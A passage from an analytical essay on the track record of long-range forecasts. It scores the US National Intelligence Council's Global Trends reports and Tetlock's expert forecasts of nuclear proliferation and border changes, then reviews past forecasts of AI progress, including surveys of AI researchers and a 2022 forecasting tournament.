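| Arab uprisings | After | Possible: "the sudden rise of a Web-connected opposition" | Possible: overthrow of regimes among the uncertainties | Possible: "potential for conflict will increase" |
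| Islamic State | After | Forecast: terrorist groups "will seek control" of territory | Possible: a scenario about a new caliphate | Omitted: terrorism merely "unlikely to disappear" |
| Populism in rich democracies | After | Forecast: "anti-immigrant sentiment will figure more prominently" | Omitted: "populist leaders" expected in poorer countries | Omitted |
| Global pandemic | After | After | Possible: "only a matter of time" | Possible: "virulent human respiratory illness" |
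| War in Europe | After | Dismissed: Russia will "lack the resources to impose its will" | Dismissed: Russian control of neighbours "seems improbable" | Omitted |
| AI | After | After | After | Omitted |

In 24 of the 36 cells, the shift fell within the edition's period. Global Trends forecast the shift in 7 of these cells, raised it as possible in 8, dismissed it in 3 and omitted it in 6. Four of the seven forecasts are about China, whose economy had been growing quickly for nearly twenty years by 1997. Without China, Global Trends forecast the shift in 3 of 20 cells.

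Some of these marks are generous. The 2000 edition gets its mark on Islamic State for a sentence about the weakest states in general, and it described Iraq mainly as a strong state that might build missiles and a nuclear weapon. It forecast that anti-immigrant feeling would matter more in Western European politics but made no similar forecast for the United States. A stricter scorer might move both marks to "possible". It would be harder to justify raising the marks for Russia.

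The list is also made up entirely of things that happened, so it gives a dismissed share and not a base rate.

### Near misses and a weak Russia

*Global Trends 2010*, published in 1997, forecast that adversaries would make more use of terrorism, but wrongly judged that by 2010 no country, ideology or movement would threaten American interests on a global scale. Al-Qaeda attacked two American embassies in Africa in 1998 and killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States on 11 September 2001. The Council had changed its view by 2000, nine months before the September 11 attack. CIA's *"Global Trends 2015" Terrorism-Related Excerpts* forecast that terrorism would become more sophisticated and more lethal, and that groups from the Middle East and southwest Asia were the most likely to threaten the United States. The excerpts did not predict a day or a method, but it is hard to see what more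 a fifteen-year forecast could have offered.

The same report partly anticipated the Arab uprisings. It described a sudden online opposition as something that might change the fate of individual countries, and it listed violent upheaval in Egypt, Jordan and Saudi Arabia as a possible discontinuity. Egypt's president fell in February 2011 after protests that people had partly organised on Facebook. But the report's main account of the region predicted that the internet would remain confined to a small elite, so the forecasters evidently had the right idea but gave it little weight.

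Defense One's *What US Intelligence Thought 2020 Would Look Like* went through the 2004 edition in the same way. In one scenario, a young preacher proclaims a caliphate that wins followers online and in ungoverned territory. Ten years later a caliphate was proclaimed, but its caliph led an army that filmed beheadings, whereas the fictional one was moderate enough for the Pope to approach him. In another scenario, the UN secretary-general complains in 2020 about "America First" groups that want the UN out of New York, but the scenario does not include a president from that movement, as the US had in 2020.

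Two Global Trends reports correctly anticipated a pandemic. Global Trends 2020, published in 2004, said that a pandemic could slow or even stop globalisation. Global Trends 2025, published in 2008, described a new respiratory illness that would probably emerge where people live close together and near animals, for instance in China, and named the SARS coronavirus among the candidates. Neither report gave a probability.

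Russia is the one case where the forecasts got worse. In 1997 the Council thought that if Russian nationalism turned outwards, it would most likely lead to an effort to rebuild a sphere of influence over Russia's immediate neighbours. It also expected Russia to be too weak to project force beyond its close neighbours, which was a fair forecast, since Ukraine is a close neighbour. In 2000 the Council thought Russia would lack the resources to impose its will even on the former Soviet republics, and by 2004 it thought Russian control over them improbable. Russia invaded Georgia in 2008, seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

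The reports dismissed Russia as a major player mostly because of its shrinking population, bad public health and modest economy. Pavgi reports in *What the Intelligence Community Thought Would Happen in 2015* that David Gordon, one of the 2000 edition's main authors, still described Russia as a great power in decline even after Crimea. He may be right, but a declining power can still start a war. The error was to assume that a weak Russia would be restrained, much as analysts in the 1980s had assumed that the Kremlin's strong police would keep the Soviet Union stable.

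Only the 2008 edition's forecast period included the rise of AI. That edition's candidates for disruptive technology included service robots, better energy storage, and drugs and implants to sharpen human thinking, but not general-purpose AI as a force of its own. The 1997 and 2000 editions did not discuss AI. Seven years before the iPhone, however, the 2000 edition correctly expected that people would go online almost anywhere with hand-held devices.

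### What the Council expected and did not get

Forecasts of change that didn't happen are as easy to find in these reports as changes they missed. *Global Trends 2010*, published in 1997, said that the next fifteen years "will witness the transformation of North Korea" and an end to military tension on the peninsula. It also anticipated a Palestinian state, at least de facto, by 2010. *Global Trends 2015*, published in 2000, forecast that world economic growth would return to the rates of the 1960s and early 1970s. Growth averaged about 3% a year up to 2015, against about 5% in the 1960s. The report also said that Beijing's power to control information would probably shrink sharply, a hope many people shared at the time.

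Most such statements have no number attached, and the Council rarely explains how it reached the figures it does give. The one forecast from the 2000 edition that Mullins could check, which failed, therefore says little about the report as a whole. A less strict scorer can find more in the parts about population and energy:

| Quantity | Forecast in 2000 for 2015 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| World population | 7.2 billion | About 7.4 billion |
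| Population of South Africa | 38.7 million | About 55 million |
| Population of Russia | Possibly as low as 130–135 million | About 144 million, without Crimea |
| World oil demand, barrels a day | Over 100 million | About 95 million |
| Growth in energy demand since 2000 | Nearly 50% | About 40% |
| Growth in natural gas use since 2000 | Over 100% | About 45% |
| Nuclear energy use | Same as in 2000 | About the same |

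Global Trends 2015 made these population forecasts with fairly high confidence. The world total was close, as such totals usually are, but the figure for South Africa was 30% too low. The report projected that AIDS would shrink the country's population. Drugs that kept patients alive already existed in 2000, but few Africans could afford them. Within a few years prices fell steeply, and governments and donors began to pay for treatment. The forecast had assumed that the epidemic would continue on its existing course.

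Global Trends 2015, published in 2000, listed eight discontinuities, which make a small but useful test because they were chosen in advance as departures from the likely course. By 2015 none had happened exactly as worded, and three had happened in part. Egypt had the upheaval described, but Jordan and Saudi Arabia did not. Terrorist networks had spread and gained allies in many countries. Nigeria, one of four states the report named, was failing to contain a religious insurgency. The alliance between Europe and the United States had not collapsed, China, India and Russia had not formed a bloc against the West, and there was no Asian Monetary Fund. There had also been no new epidemic on the scale of AIDS and no lasting global movement against globalisation, though both look less far-fetched now than they did in 2015.

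Three of the eight items partly came true, which is a high rate for things the Council thought would probably not happen. But the items are loosely worded, several combine separate events, and the Council had presumably picked possibilities it took seriously.

### Preparing rather than predicting

The Council's main reply is that it was not making predictions. Its page announcing the 2008 edition, *NIC 2025 project*, describes it as "not meant to be an exercise in prediction". Gordon likewise told Pavgi that the 2000 edition was an exploration of likely and potential changes. The latest edition, *Global Trends* (March 2021), aims to help readers "prepare for an array of possible futures" and disclaims any specific prediction of the world in 2040.

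This defence is partly right. A government can prepare for a pandemic without knowing the year, so it would be unreasonable to mark the Council down for giving no date. But the defence fits the scenarios and discontinuities much better than the rest of the text. The 2000 report contains hundreds of sentences with "will" in them, and a planner who read that Russia would lack the resources to impose its will on its neighbours had good reason to take that as a forecast.

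If the reports are meant to help people prepare, they should be judged by whether anyone did. Treverton's own example is discouraging. He recalls that an earlier edition had laid out almost exactly what happened with Covid-19, "yet it came as a surprise". One reason may be that the edition gave the possibility no probability. An official with a limited budget and a list of a dozen alarming possibilities cannot tell which to act on without knowing how likely each one is. A forecaster who names a possibility without odds also cannot be wrong about it, so "possible" is the easiest mark in the table to earn. The eight cells with that mark cannot be given a Brier score until someone assigns them probabilities.

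In 2015, Treverton thought the 2000 edition had done "pretty well", apart from too much straight-line projection. He also thinks the reports look only five to ten years ahead, whatever date is on the cover. He would have added wild cards to the 2021 edition, including the break-up of the United States, the sudden collapse of Russia or Saudi Arabia, and the use of a nuclear weapon.

James Wirtz, a professor at the Naval Postgraduate School, and Roger George, a former CIA analyst, studied the 2008 Global Trends report in more depth. According to the summary of their work in *Assessing Futures Intelligence* (*Political Science Quarterly*, 2022), they argue that several analytical biases shaped the report and that American futures estimates generally neglect one critical factor. They also complain that scholars and practitioners have spent little time on why some estimates succeed, why others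 fail, and why some important developments go unnoticed.

The National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2025* (2008) has at least one visible slant, toward the concerns of the year it was written. It was prepared during a financial crisis that had begun on Wall Street, not long after oil prices hit a record high. An edited version lists among its certainties a world with several great powers, a continuing shift of wealth from West to East, and pressure on energy, food and water, all of which were already in the headlines in 2008. The shift of wealth did continue, so projecting current concerns forward was not always a mistake. But the report omits four of the seven structural shifts that fell in its period, the worst result of the four editions, even though it involved more consultation than the first two. Seven cases are too few to prove a trend, but they give no sign that the Council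 was learning from its misses.

### The end of the series

The Council will not produce another *Global Trends* report soon. On 20 August 2025, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, began a reorganisation that cut its size by more than 40% (ODNI, 2025). Tulsi Gabbard, then its director, eliminated several units, including the Strategic Futures Group, whose main job was to write *Global Trends*. The edition due in 2025 was never published.

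According to ODNI's *Fact Sheet*, the reason was that Gabbard's team had reviewed the draft and found that it violated professional standards of analysis to push a political agenda that ran counter to the president's national security priorities. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, denied that the reports had ever had a political agenda, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. Former officials thought the real problem was the draft's treatment of climate change. Outsiders cannot judge because the draft is not public. But fitting the government's priorities does not make a long-range forecast more likely to be right, and MacEachin's 1988 remark suggests that other forecasts may go unpublished when analysts know which ones their superiors want.

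The agencies still publish a public threat report, ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), but it does not replace *Global Trends*. The report, released in March, has sections on AI and quantum computing but covers mainly the next year. The 2021 edition of *Global Trends*, which looks to 2040, is therefore the latest in that series. The target years of that edition and the two before it have not yet arrived, and outsiders will have to score the forecasts.

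## Expert forecasts from 1988 and 1997 of nuclear weapons and borders

*Global Trends* named many possibilities without giving odds for them. In 1997, the year of its first edition, Philip Tetlock asked a group of specialists and well-read generalists to estimate the chance that particular countries would openly become nuclear powers, or that particular borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. He had asked a smaller group the nuclear questions in 1988. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them all in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

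The study is small, but it gives a probability for every forecast, even those about events the forecasters thought would never happen. This gives us a rare chance to check whether they were right to dismiss those events over a quarter of a century.

### What Tetlock had found over shorter periods

The questions were a sideline of the project behind Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He recruited 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and by 2003 he had 82,361 forecasts from them (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007, *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*). When he sorted outcomes into "better", "same" and "worse", the experts often did worse than someone who gave each a one-in-three chance. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that the average expert did slightly better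 than random guessing and slightly worse than a simple rule that predicted more of the same. The experts who did worst tended to apply one favourite idea to everything and were far more likely than the others to call an outcome "certain" or "impossible".

According to a review of *Superforecasting*, the 2015 book by Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner, about 15% of the events to which experts gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of the events they considered certain did not happen.

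Muehlhauser looked up the project's published scores and found a smaller drop in accuracy between short and long horizons than he had expected from common claims about it. People often cite the project as proof that experts cannot see more than five years ahead, and Tetlock encouraged this himself, writing in 2015 that there was no evidence that forecasters "can predict anything ten years out beyond the excruciatingly obvious". The long-term forecasts in those scores were mostly for three to five years, because only a few of the ten-year ones had come due by 2005. None of the 25-year forecasts could be scored by then.

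### Questions with some chance of going either way

Four of the 13 participants in 1988 were specialists in nuclear weapons. Of the 34 in 1997, 11 were nuclear specialists and 9 were specialists in secession and border disputes, and a participant could be both. Tetlock let participants classify their own expertise, though in 1997 he told them to claim it only if they had written on the subject. Everyone answered on a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The nuclear questions took about an hour, or roughly a minute per forecast.

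Tetlock and his colleagues wanted questions that were harder than whether Iceland will build a bomb but easier than who will be the American president in 25 years. They looked for things that change slowly, with between 5% and 25% of cases changing over 25 years. The nuclear list covered countries that had a weapons programme, had given one up, or could plausibly build a bomb. For borders, they chose disputes and separatist movements that an attentive newspaper reader could imagine coming to a head. The base rates therefore apply only to developments that somebody took seriously at the time.

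A country counted as a new nuclear power if it declared its weapons and had tested at least one. India and Pakistan met both conditions in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea were on both the 1988 and 1997 lists, while India was only on the first, so 5 of the 42 questions (12%) resolved yes over 25 years, all because of these three countries.

On borders, 9 of 40 questions (23%) ended in a change:

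- secessions from Sudan and Ethiopia
- new borders or control of territory between Ethiopia and Eritrea, Ethiopia and Somalia, Armenia and Azerbaijan, Russia and Georgia, Russia and Ukraine, Serbia and Croatia, and Serbia and Kosovo

Some of these changes count only under a broad definition, which included ones imposed by force that few states recognised. The Ethiopian secession is puzzling, because Eritrea had already become independent in 1993 and Tetlock and colleagues don't name another secession. They tested two of their own debatable classifications. Scoring Ethiopia and Eritrea as unchanged made almost no difference, while scoring the border between China and India as changed somewhat lowered the measured accuracy of the 25-year forecasts.

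### Specialists, generalists and two simple rules

The table compares the forecasters' Brier scores, where lower is better, with those of two simple rules. The no-change rule gives every event a probability of 0%, so its score is the share of events that happened. The base-rate rule gives every event a probability equal to that share, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Questions | Years ahead | No change | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
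|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear | 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear | 25 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Both groups beat both rules at 10 and 25 years, even though the base-rate rule had the benefit of hindsight. They did better than Tetlock's shorter-range work would suggest. Nuclear specialists clearly outperformed the generalists, but border specialists did no better than generalists at any horizon. Errors grew about two and a half times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons.

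The average probabilities show where these scores came from:

| Questions | Years ahead | Happened: non-experts | Happened: experts | Did not happen: non-experts | Did not happen: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 5 | 38% | 58% | 5% | 3% |
| Nuclear | 10 | 44% | 62% | 6% | 4% |
| Nuclear | 25 | 52% | 72% | 13% | 9% |
| Borders | 5 | 37% | 28% | 4% | 3% |
| Borders | 10 | 46% | 37% | 7% | 6% |
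| Borders | 25 | 41% | 37% | 14% | 14% |

The specialists were very good at distinguishing countries that would have nuclear weapons from those that would not. In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentaries on the study, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues report that the specialists' 25-year forecasts averaged 75% for India, 72% for North Korea and 71% for Pakistan. The forecasts for Taiwan and Japan were 1% and 5%. The specialists' big false alarm was Iran, at 52%.

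The generalists gave an average probability of 46% to border changes that happened within 10 years, but only 41% to the larger set that happened within 25 years. The probability of a given change cannot fall as the period gets longer, so they must have given the later changes less, at most about 35% on average. The later changes include South Sudan's independence in 2011 and Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014. A 35% probability is still far from dismissing a change, and the average doesn't show how much forecasters differed.

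The specialists' lead on nuclear questions is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the test treats 126 combinations of country, starting year and horizon as separate pieces of evidence, when only three countries ever changed status. An example in the reply by Tetlock and colleagues shows the problem. A government that acted whenever a specialist's five-year forecast reached 30% would have caught 82% of the cases of proliferation, with false alarms in 4% of the other cases. But Pakistan was the only country that went nuclear within five years of a forecast, and only eleven specialists had rated it. The 82% therefore means that nine of those eleven gave Pakistan at least a 30% chance in 1997, a year before it tested.

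Three political scientists wrote commentaries on the study and gave different reasons why expertise helped in forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons but not changes to borders. Poast, in *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, thinks nuclear programmes are so technical that a newspaper reader would miss a lot, and especially underestimate how hard it is to build a weapon, while border disputes are easier for an outsider to understand. Treisman (2024), in *What is predictable?*, argues that expertise helps most when causes are regular enough to learn but not so regular that everyone sees them. Building a bomb has well-defined requirements, whereas borders change in too many different ways for expertise to help much.

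Solingen (2024), in *Nuclear cascades or more of the same?*, suggests that the generalists reasoned like neorealists, who hold that states in a lawless world must look after their own security, and so many threatened countries with the necessary industry should eventually want a bomb. The generalists did give higher probabilities than the specialists to Egypt, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Saudi Arabia and Iraq, none of which acquired one. But they also gave lower probabilities to India, Pakistan and North Korea, where a neorealist would have expected the same pressures. This looks more like the generalists staying closer to the middle of the scale because they had less information than like them applying a mistaken theory. With only three cases of proliferation, though, the data can't really separate these explanations.

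### What a zero meant

About 65% of the forecasts were zero. Some forecasters complained that the scale had nothing between 0 and 10%, and Tetlock told them to round down to zero if they thought the probability was closer to zero than to 10%. A zero could therefore mean that a forecaster thought something was impossible or gave it a 4% chance.

Of the forecasts that rated an event below 50%, 3% were wrong on nuclear weapons (83 of 2,503) and 9% on borders (310 of 3,304). These figures include events rated at zero, for which Tetlock and colleagues don't report a separate rate. Forecasts above 50% were wrong much more often. On nuclear weapons, the event did not happen in 23% of the specialists' forecasts and 45% of the generalists'. On borders, the figures were 24% and 27%.

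The logarithmic scores put a ceiling on the share of zeros that were wrong. To calculate them, Tetlock and colleagues treated each zero as 1%, so every zero given to an event that happened added a penalty of 4.6 points. The penalties for all 6,516 forecasts in the main tables come to roughly 1,700 points. At least 740 of these points must come from other forecasts, about 430 from probabilities given to things that did not happen and about 310 from probabilities below 100% given to things that did. That leaves

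(1,700 − 740) ÷ 4.6 ≈ 210 wrong zeros

out of about 4,235, or 5%. The true share is probably lower, because 740 is the least that the other forecasts could have cost.

If zero meant "less than 5%", as the instructions implied, an upper limit of 5% on the share of wrong zeros is consistent with good calibration. If some forecasters meant that the event could not happen, even 2 or 3% of wrong zeros would be a serious error. The answers don't show which meaning each forecaster had in mind. But the zeros were clearly informative, since 12% of all the forecasts were about something that then happened. They also failed much less often than forecasts of "little or no chance" in the rest of Tetlock's project, which were wrong 15% of the time, although those questions often covered faster-moving things, such as elections and growth rates.

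All of these percentages are based on only about twelve separate events. One surprising border change could make thirty forecasters wrong at once, so the percentages might have been very different in another quarter-century.

### How small risks add up

Rounding a small risk down to zero does more harm when the forecast covers a longer period. If an event has a probability f each year, the chance that it doesn't happen in a given year is 1 − f. If the risk stays constant and each year is independent of the others, the chance that it doesn't happen in T years is (1 − f) multiplied by itself T times. The chance that it happens at least once is therefore

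P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

Tetlock and colleagues give the example of nuclear war, where a 1% risk each year compounds to 63.4% over a century (1 − 0.99^100). People who add up the yearly risks get 100%, which is too high, and those who average them get 1%, which is far too low.

Psychologists have repeatedly found that people underestimate how quickly such risks accumulate. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that people judging a country first form an impression of its character and capabilities, for instance that it is aggressive and could build a bomb. That impression has no time span. People convert it into a probability for the first period and then anchor on that number, so their answer for 25 years stays too close to their answer for five.

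The forecasters did better than that, though not perfectly. On average, they raised their probabilities by 4 percentage points between 5 and 10 years and by another 8 points between 10 and 25. Tetlock and colleagues also used the formula to calculate what each person's later answers should have been, given their 5-year answer. For example, someone who gives 20% for 5 years should give 36% for 10 and 67% for 25. The actual answers differed from the formula's by 8 points on average. Most people who started at 10% or more gave later answers that were lower than the formula's, and the nuclear specialists' answers were the closest to it.

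If a forecaster's five-year probability is zero, this formula gives zero for any number of years. But Tetlock's instructions required someone who believed the five-year risk was 4% to write zero. A 4% risk in each of five such periods gives a 25-year risk of 1 − 0.96^5, or 18%, which is close to the actual 25-year rate of border change. It can therefore be reasonable to dismiss a development over the next five years but not over the next twenty-five.

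Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge another possible reading, which is that the forecasters were right to depart from the formula because the risk was not constant. They doubt that this applies to 1997 to 2022, but their own border figures fit it fairly well:

| Share of border questions with a change | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 10% | 13% | 23% |
| Average forecast | 7% | 11% | 20% |
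| Formula applied to the actual five-year share | 10% | 19% | 41% |

Compounding the share of borders that actually changed within five years would have greatly overestimated the share that changed by 2022. Some of that gap would be expected even if each border's risk stayed constant, because the least stable borders tend to change first and leave the more stable ones. Still, the forecasters' supposed failure to raise their estimates enough for longer periods brought their average closer to the truth than compounding would have.

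On average, the forecasters slightly underestimated border changes at every horizon. Tetlock and colleagues call this underestimate significant only at five years, although their interval for all forecasters at 25 years also excludes zero. The forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons over 25 years by about 6 points. Both errors were small, and they went in opposite directions. Neither resembles the overconfidence of the Hudson Institute's list, where fewer than half of the "very likely" innovations arrived.

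### How much weight the study can bear

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were small, their measure of expertise was crude, their scale was poor and their forecasters had little time. They also concede that they made accurate forecasts more likely by "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". A study of slow-moving variables can show that some things are predictable 25 years ahead, but not what share of important things are.

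Poast's more basic objection is that a good theory makes conditional forecasts. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to large-scale war, but a footnote made this conditional on NATO dissolving. NATO grew instead, so Poast considers the forecast quite accurate. That seems too generous, since a forecast is untested if its condition never came about. A government deciding how to prepare also needs to know how likely the condition is, and the probabilities in Tetlock's study at least combine that likelihood with the conditional forecast. Tetlock and colleagues accept that knowing what could raise or lower a risk would be more useful to policymakers than a single number.

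The specialists' good record also depends on a catastrophe not having happened. In 1997 the forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat:

| Period from 1997 | Nuclear specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

No nuclear war had broken out by 2022, so the specialists scored better. If one had broken out before 2007, their average Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the 0.73 for everyone else, and the gap would have been wider on the logarithmic score. Tetlock and colleagues point out that the same would happen with any sudden disaster that specialists had thought less likely than the public did, and they therefore recommend logarithmic scoring for such questions. We can't tell from the study's one run of history whether 11% was too high, too low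 or about right.

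## Forecasts of AI progress that have come due

Tetlock asked about things that change slowly, in what turned out to be a fairly quiet period. AI has changed quickly and unevenly. People have forecast its progress since the 1950s, and the direction of their errors has changed. The founders of the field expected far too much. Recent forecasters have mostly underestimated AI systems that write, answer questions or prove theorems, and overestimated progress in robots and self-driving cars and how much AI would change work.

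### The founders' forecasts

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1960 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that a machine able to set off an explosion of scientific progress would arrive in 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date 16 years later, to about 1994, give or take ten years.

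All of these were false alarms, but some of the best-known quotations make the founders look sillier than they were. Muehlhauser (2016) read the original sources in context. Simon's remark comes from an argument about how people and machines would divide work. He expected people to keep the economic advantage in rough manual jobs, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the reporter carelessly called Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky later recalled agreeing with his colleague John McCarthy, who thought an intelligent system might take from four to four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing this view dates from 1981.

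Less famous researchers were more divided. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% expected them to take longer. The last group was right, since nobody had built such a machine by 2022. The organisers don't seem to have asked how confident respondents were, so we can't tell whether the majority who expected one within 50 years were badly overconfident or thought it only somewhat more likely than not.

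In 1966 an American advisory committee reported that useful machine translation of scientific texts was not in prospect, and the government cancelled its funding for translation projects. After about 1973, Muehlhauser found, few experts discussed human-level AI as a possibility for the next few decades, partly because they remembered how the first forecasts had turned out. One AI researcher wrote in 1976 that the field had always been "on the border of respectability". Researchers in such a field have a reason to avoid forecasts that sound strange, whatever the evidence for them. The next boom, in the early 1980s, was about expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to a narrow job such as configuring orders for computers.

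### Ninety-five dates

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the middle of any range. Among the experts, 21 of 62 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 (39%) journalists, writers and other non-experts. The two groups' predictions were spread out similarly, and so were the 15 predictions whose dates had already passed. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that experts date AI to just before their own deaths, so that it arrives in time to save them. The theory failed, as only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's life expectancy.

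They thought experts were bound to do badly at this task, because people learn good judgment from quick feedback, and nobody forecasting human-level AI had ever had it. They also distinguished progress by "grind" from progress by "insight". Grind takes work and money, as in making a video game, and managers can estimate it tolerably well. Insight depends on an idea that nobody has had yet. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how often prime numbers occur. They asked how anyone would estimate when it would be solved, and noted that mathematicians seldom try.

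The database is weaker evidence than its size suggests, since many of its 95 forecasts were probably not independent. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the individual forecasts in a collection he examined came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and a set of interviews from 2011 and 2012. Still, a preference for dates about twenty years away doesn't make every such forecast wrong. A forecast of twenty years made in 2010 pointed to 2030, which few people would now call absurd.

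### Two surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, asked 352 researchers when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. She repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording and mostly different people. In 2023 Scott Alexander graded both sets of answers in *Through a Glass Darkly*, relying partly on three judges. The table shows some of the milestones and the year by which the median researcher gave each a 50% chance of being reached. The outcomes in the two mathematics rows are based on events after his grading.

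| Milestone | Median in 2016 | Median in 2022 | First reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple sorting programs in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | 2027 | By 2026 |
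| Prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 |
| Beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Provide phone banking as well as a human | 2022 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |

The 2016 researchers' forecasts looked very good in 2023. By Alexander's count, six milestones had come earlier than their medians and six later, and only Angry Birds had fallen outside their 90% range. The 2022 researchers did very badly. Nine milestones had been reached, all before the median date, and the researchers had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of coming so early. Some, including the 2019 poker result, had happened before Grace sent out the questions, so respondents may have assumed they had misunderstood. But that can't explain the five milestones that ChatGPT reached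 about three months after the survey closed, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years. The order in which they expected milestones to be reached was also almost unrelated to the actual order.

Alexander's explanation resembles what Armstrong and Sotala found. People without a worked-out view give a number of years that sounds right for a hard but not hopeless task, and they give about the same number whenever they are asked. Researchers' predicted dates moved later by a median of three years between the surveys, halfway between the six years expected if they had done only this and the zero expected if they had stuck to fixed dates. Someone who answers "six or seven years" to every question would look right in 2016 and wrong in 2022, so the first survey's success was probably largely luck.

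The mathematical milestones are a partial exception. Researchers moved their forecast for the Putnam competition 24 years earlier and their forecast for publishable theorems 29 years earlier, by far the largest changes in the survey. But the new forecast for theorems was still 11 years too late, down from 40.

The researchers' forecasts of human-level AI also changed with the wording of the question. In 2016, when Grace asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than workers, the median answer was 2061. When she asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, the median was 2138, though she had meant both as versions of one question.

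### The tournament of 2022

If AI researchers forecast AI poorly, forecasting specialists might do better. From June to October 2022, while Grace was running her second survey, the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that Tetlock works with, brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics. Others were superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate on short-range questions in earlier tournaments. The participants debated one another and had incentives both to be accurate and to persuade.

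By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the average probability that each group had put on four results in AI:

| Result in AI | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
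| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters did dismiss the Olympiad result, since their answer of 2.3% would have counted as a zero on Tetlock's 1997 scale. Over the four results, the logarithmic score averages about 2.6 for the superforecasters and about 1.6 for the experts, which means the experts gave the four results together roughly 65 times as much probability as the superforecasters did. This ratio overstates the evidence, because all four results came from the same rapid improvement in language models. It would be fairer to count them as one large surprise, or perhaps two.

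Both groups instead overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide directly out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and the experts 60 times.

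The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about climate technology. Over all the questions the two groups were about equally accurate, so the superforecasters' caution wasn't a bad policy overall. Only 0.18 standard deviations separated the best and worst groups of participants.

Two simple rules, the no-change forecast and trend extrapolation, beat the individual forecasters, much as trend lines beat expert opinion in the reports of 1964 to 2000. The institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that kept to their trends. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence of an advantage over the no-change rule but not over trend extrapolation.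 The rules' success doesn't conflict with the surprise in AI. A forecaster who assumes no change scores well on questions where little changes and very badly on the few that involve a real break, but those few hardly show in an average over 38 questions.

The experts were far more worried about AI than the superforecasters were, and the institute had hoped the results would show whose long-range views to trust. But the participants' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-range risk. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side moved the other much during the debates, and they acknowledge limits to how well even skilled forecasters can predict rare or unprecedented events.

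### One parameter in the biological anchors model

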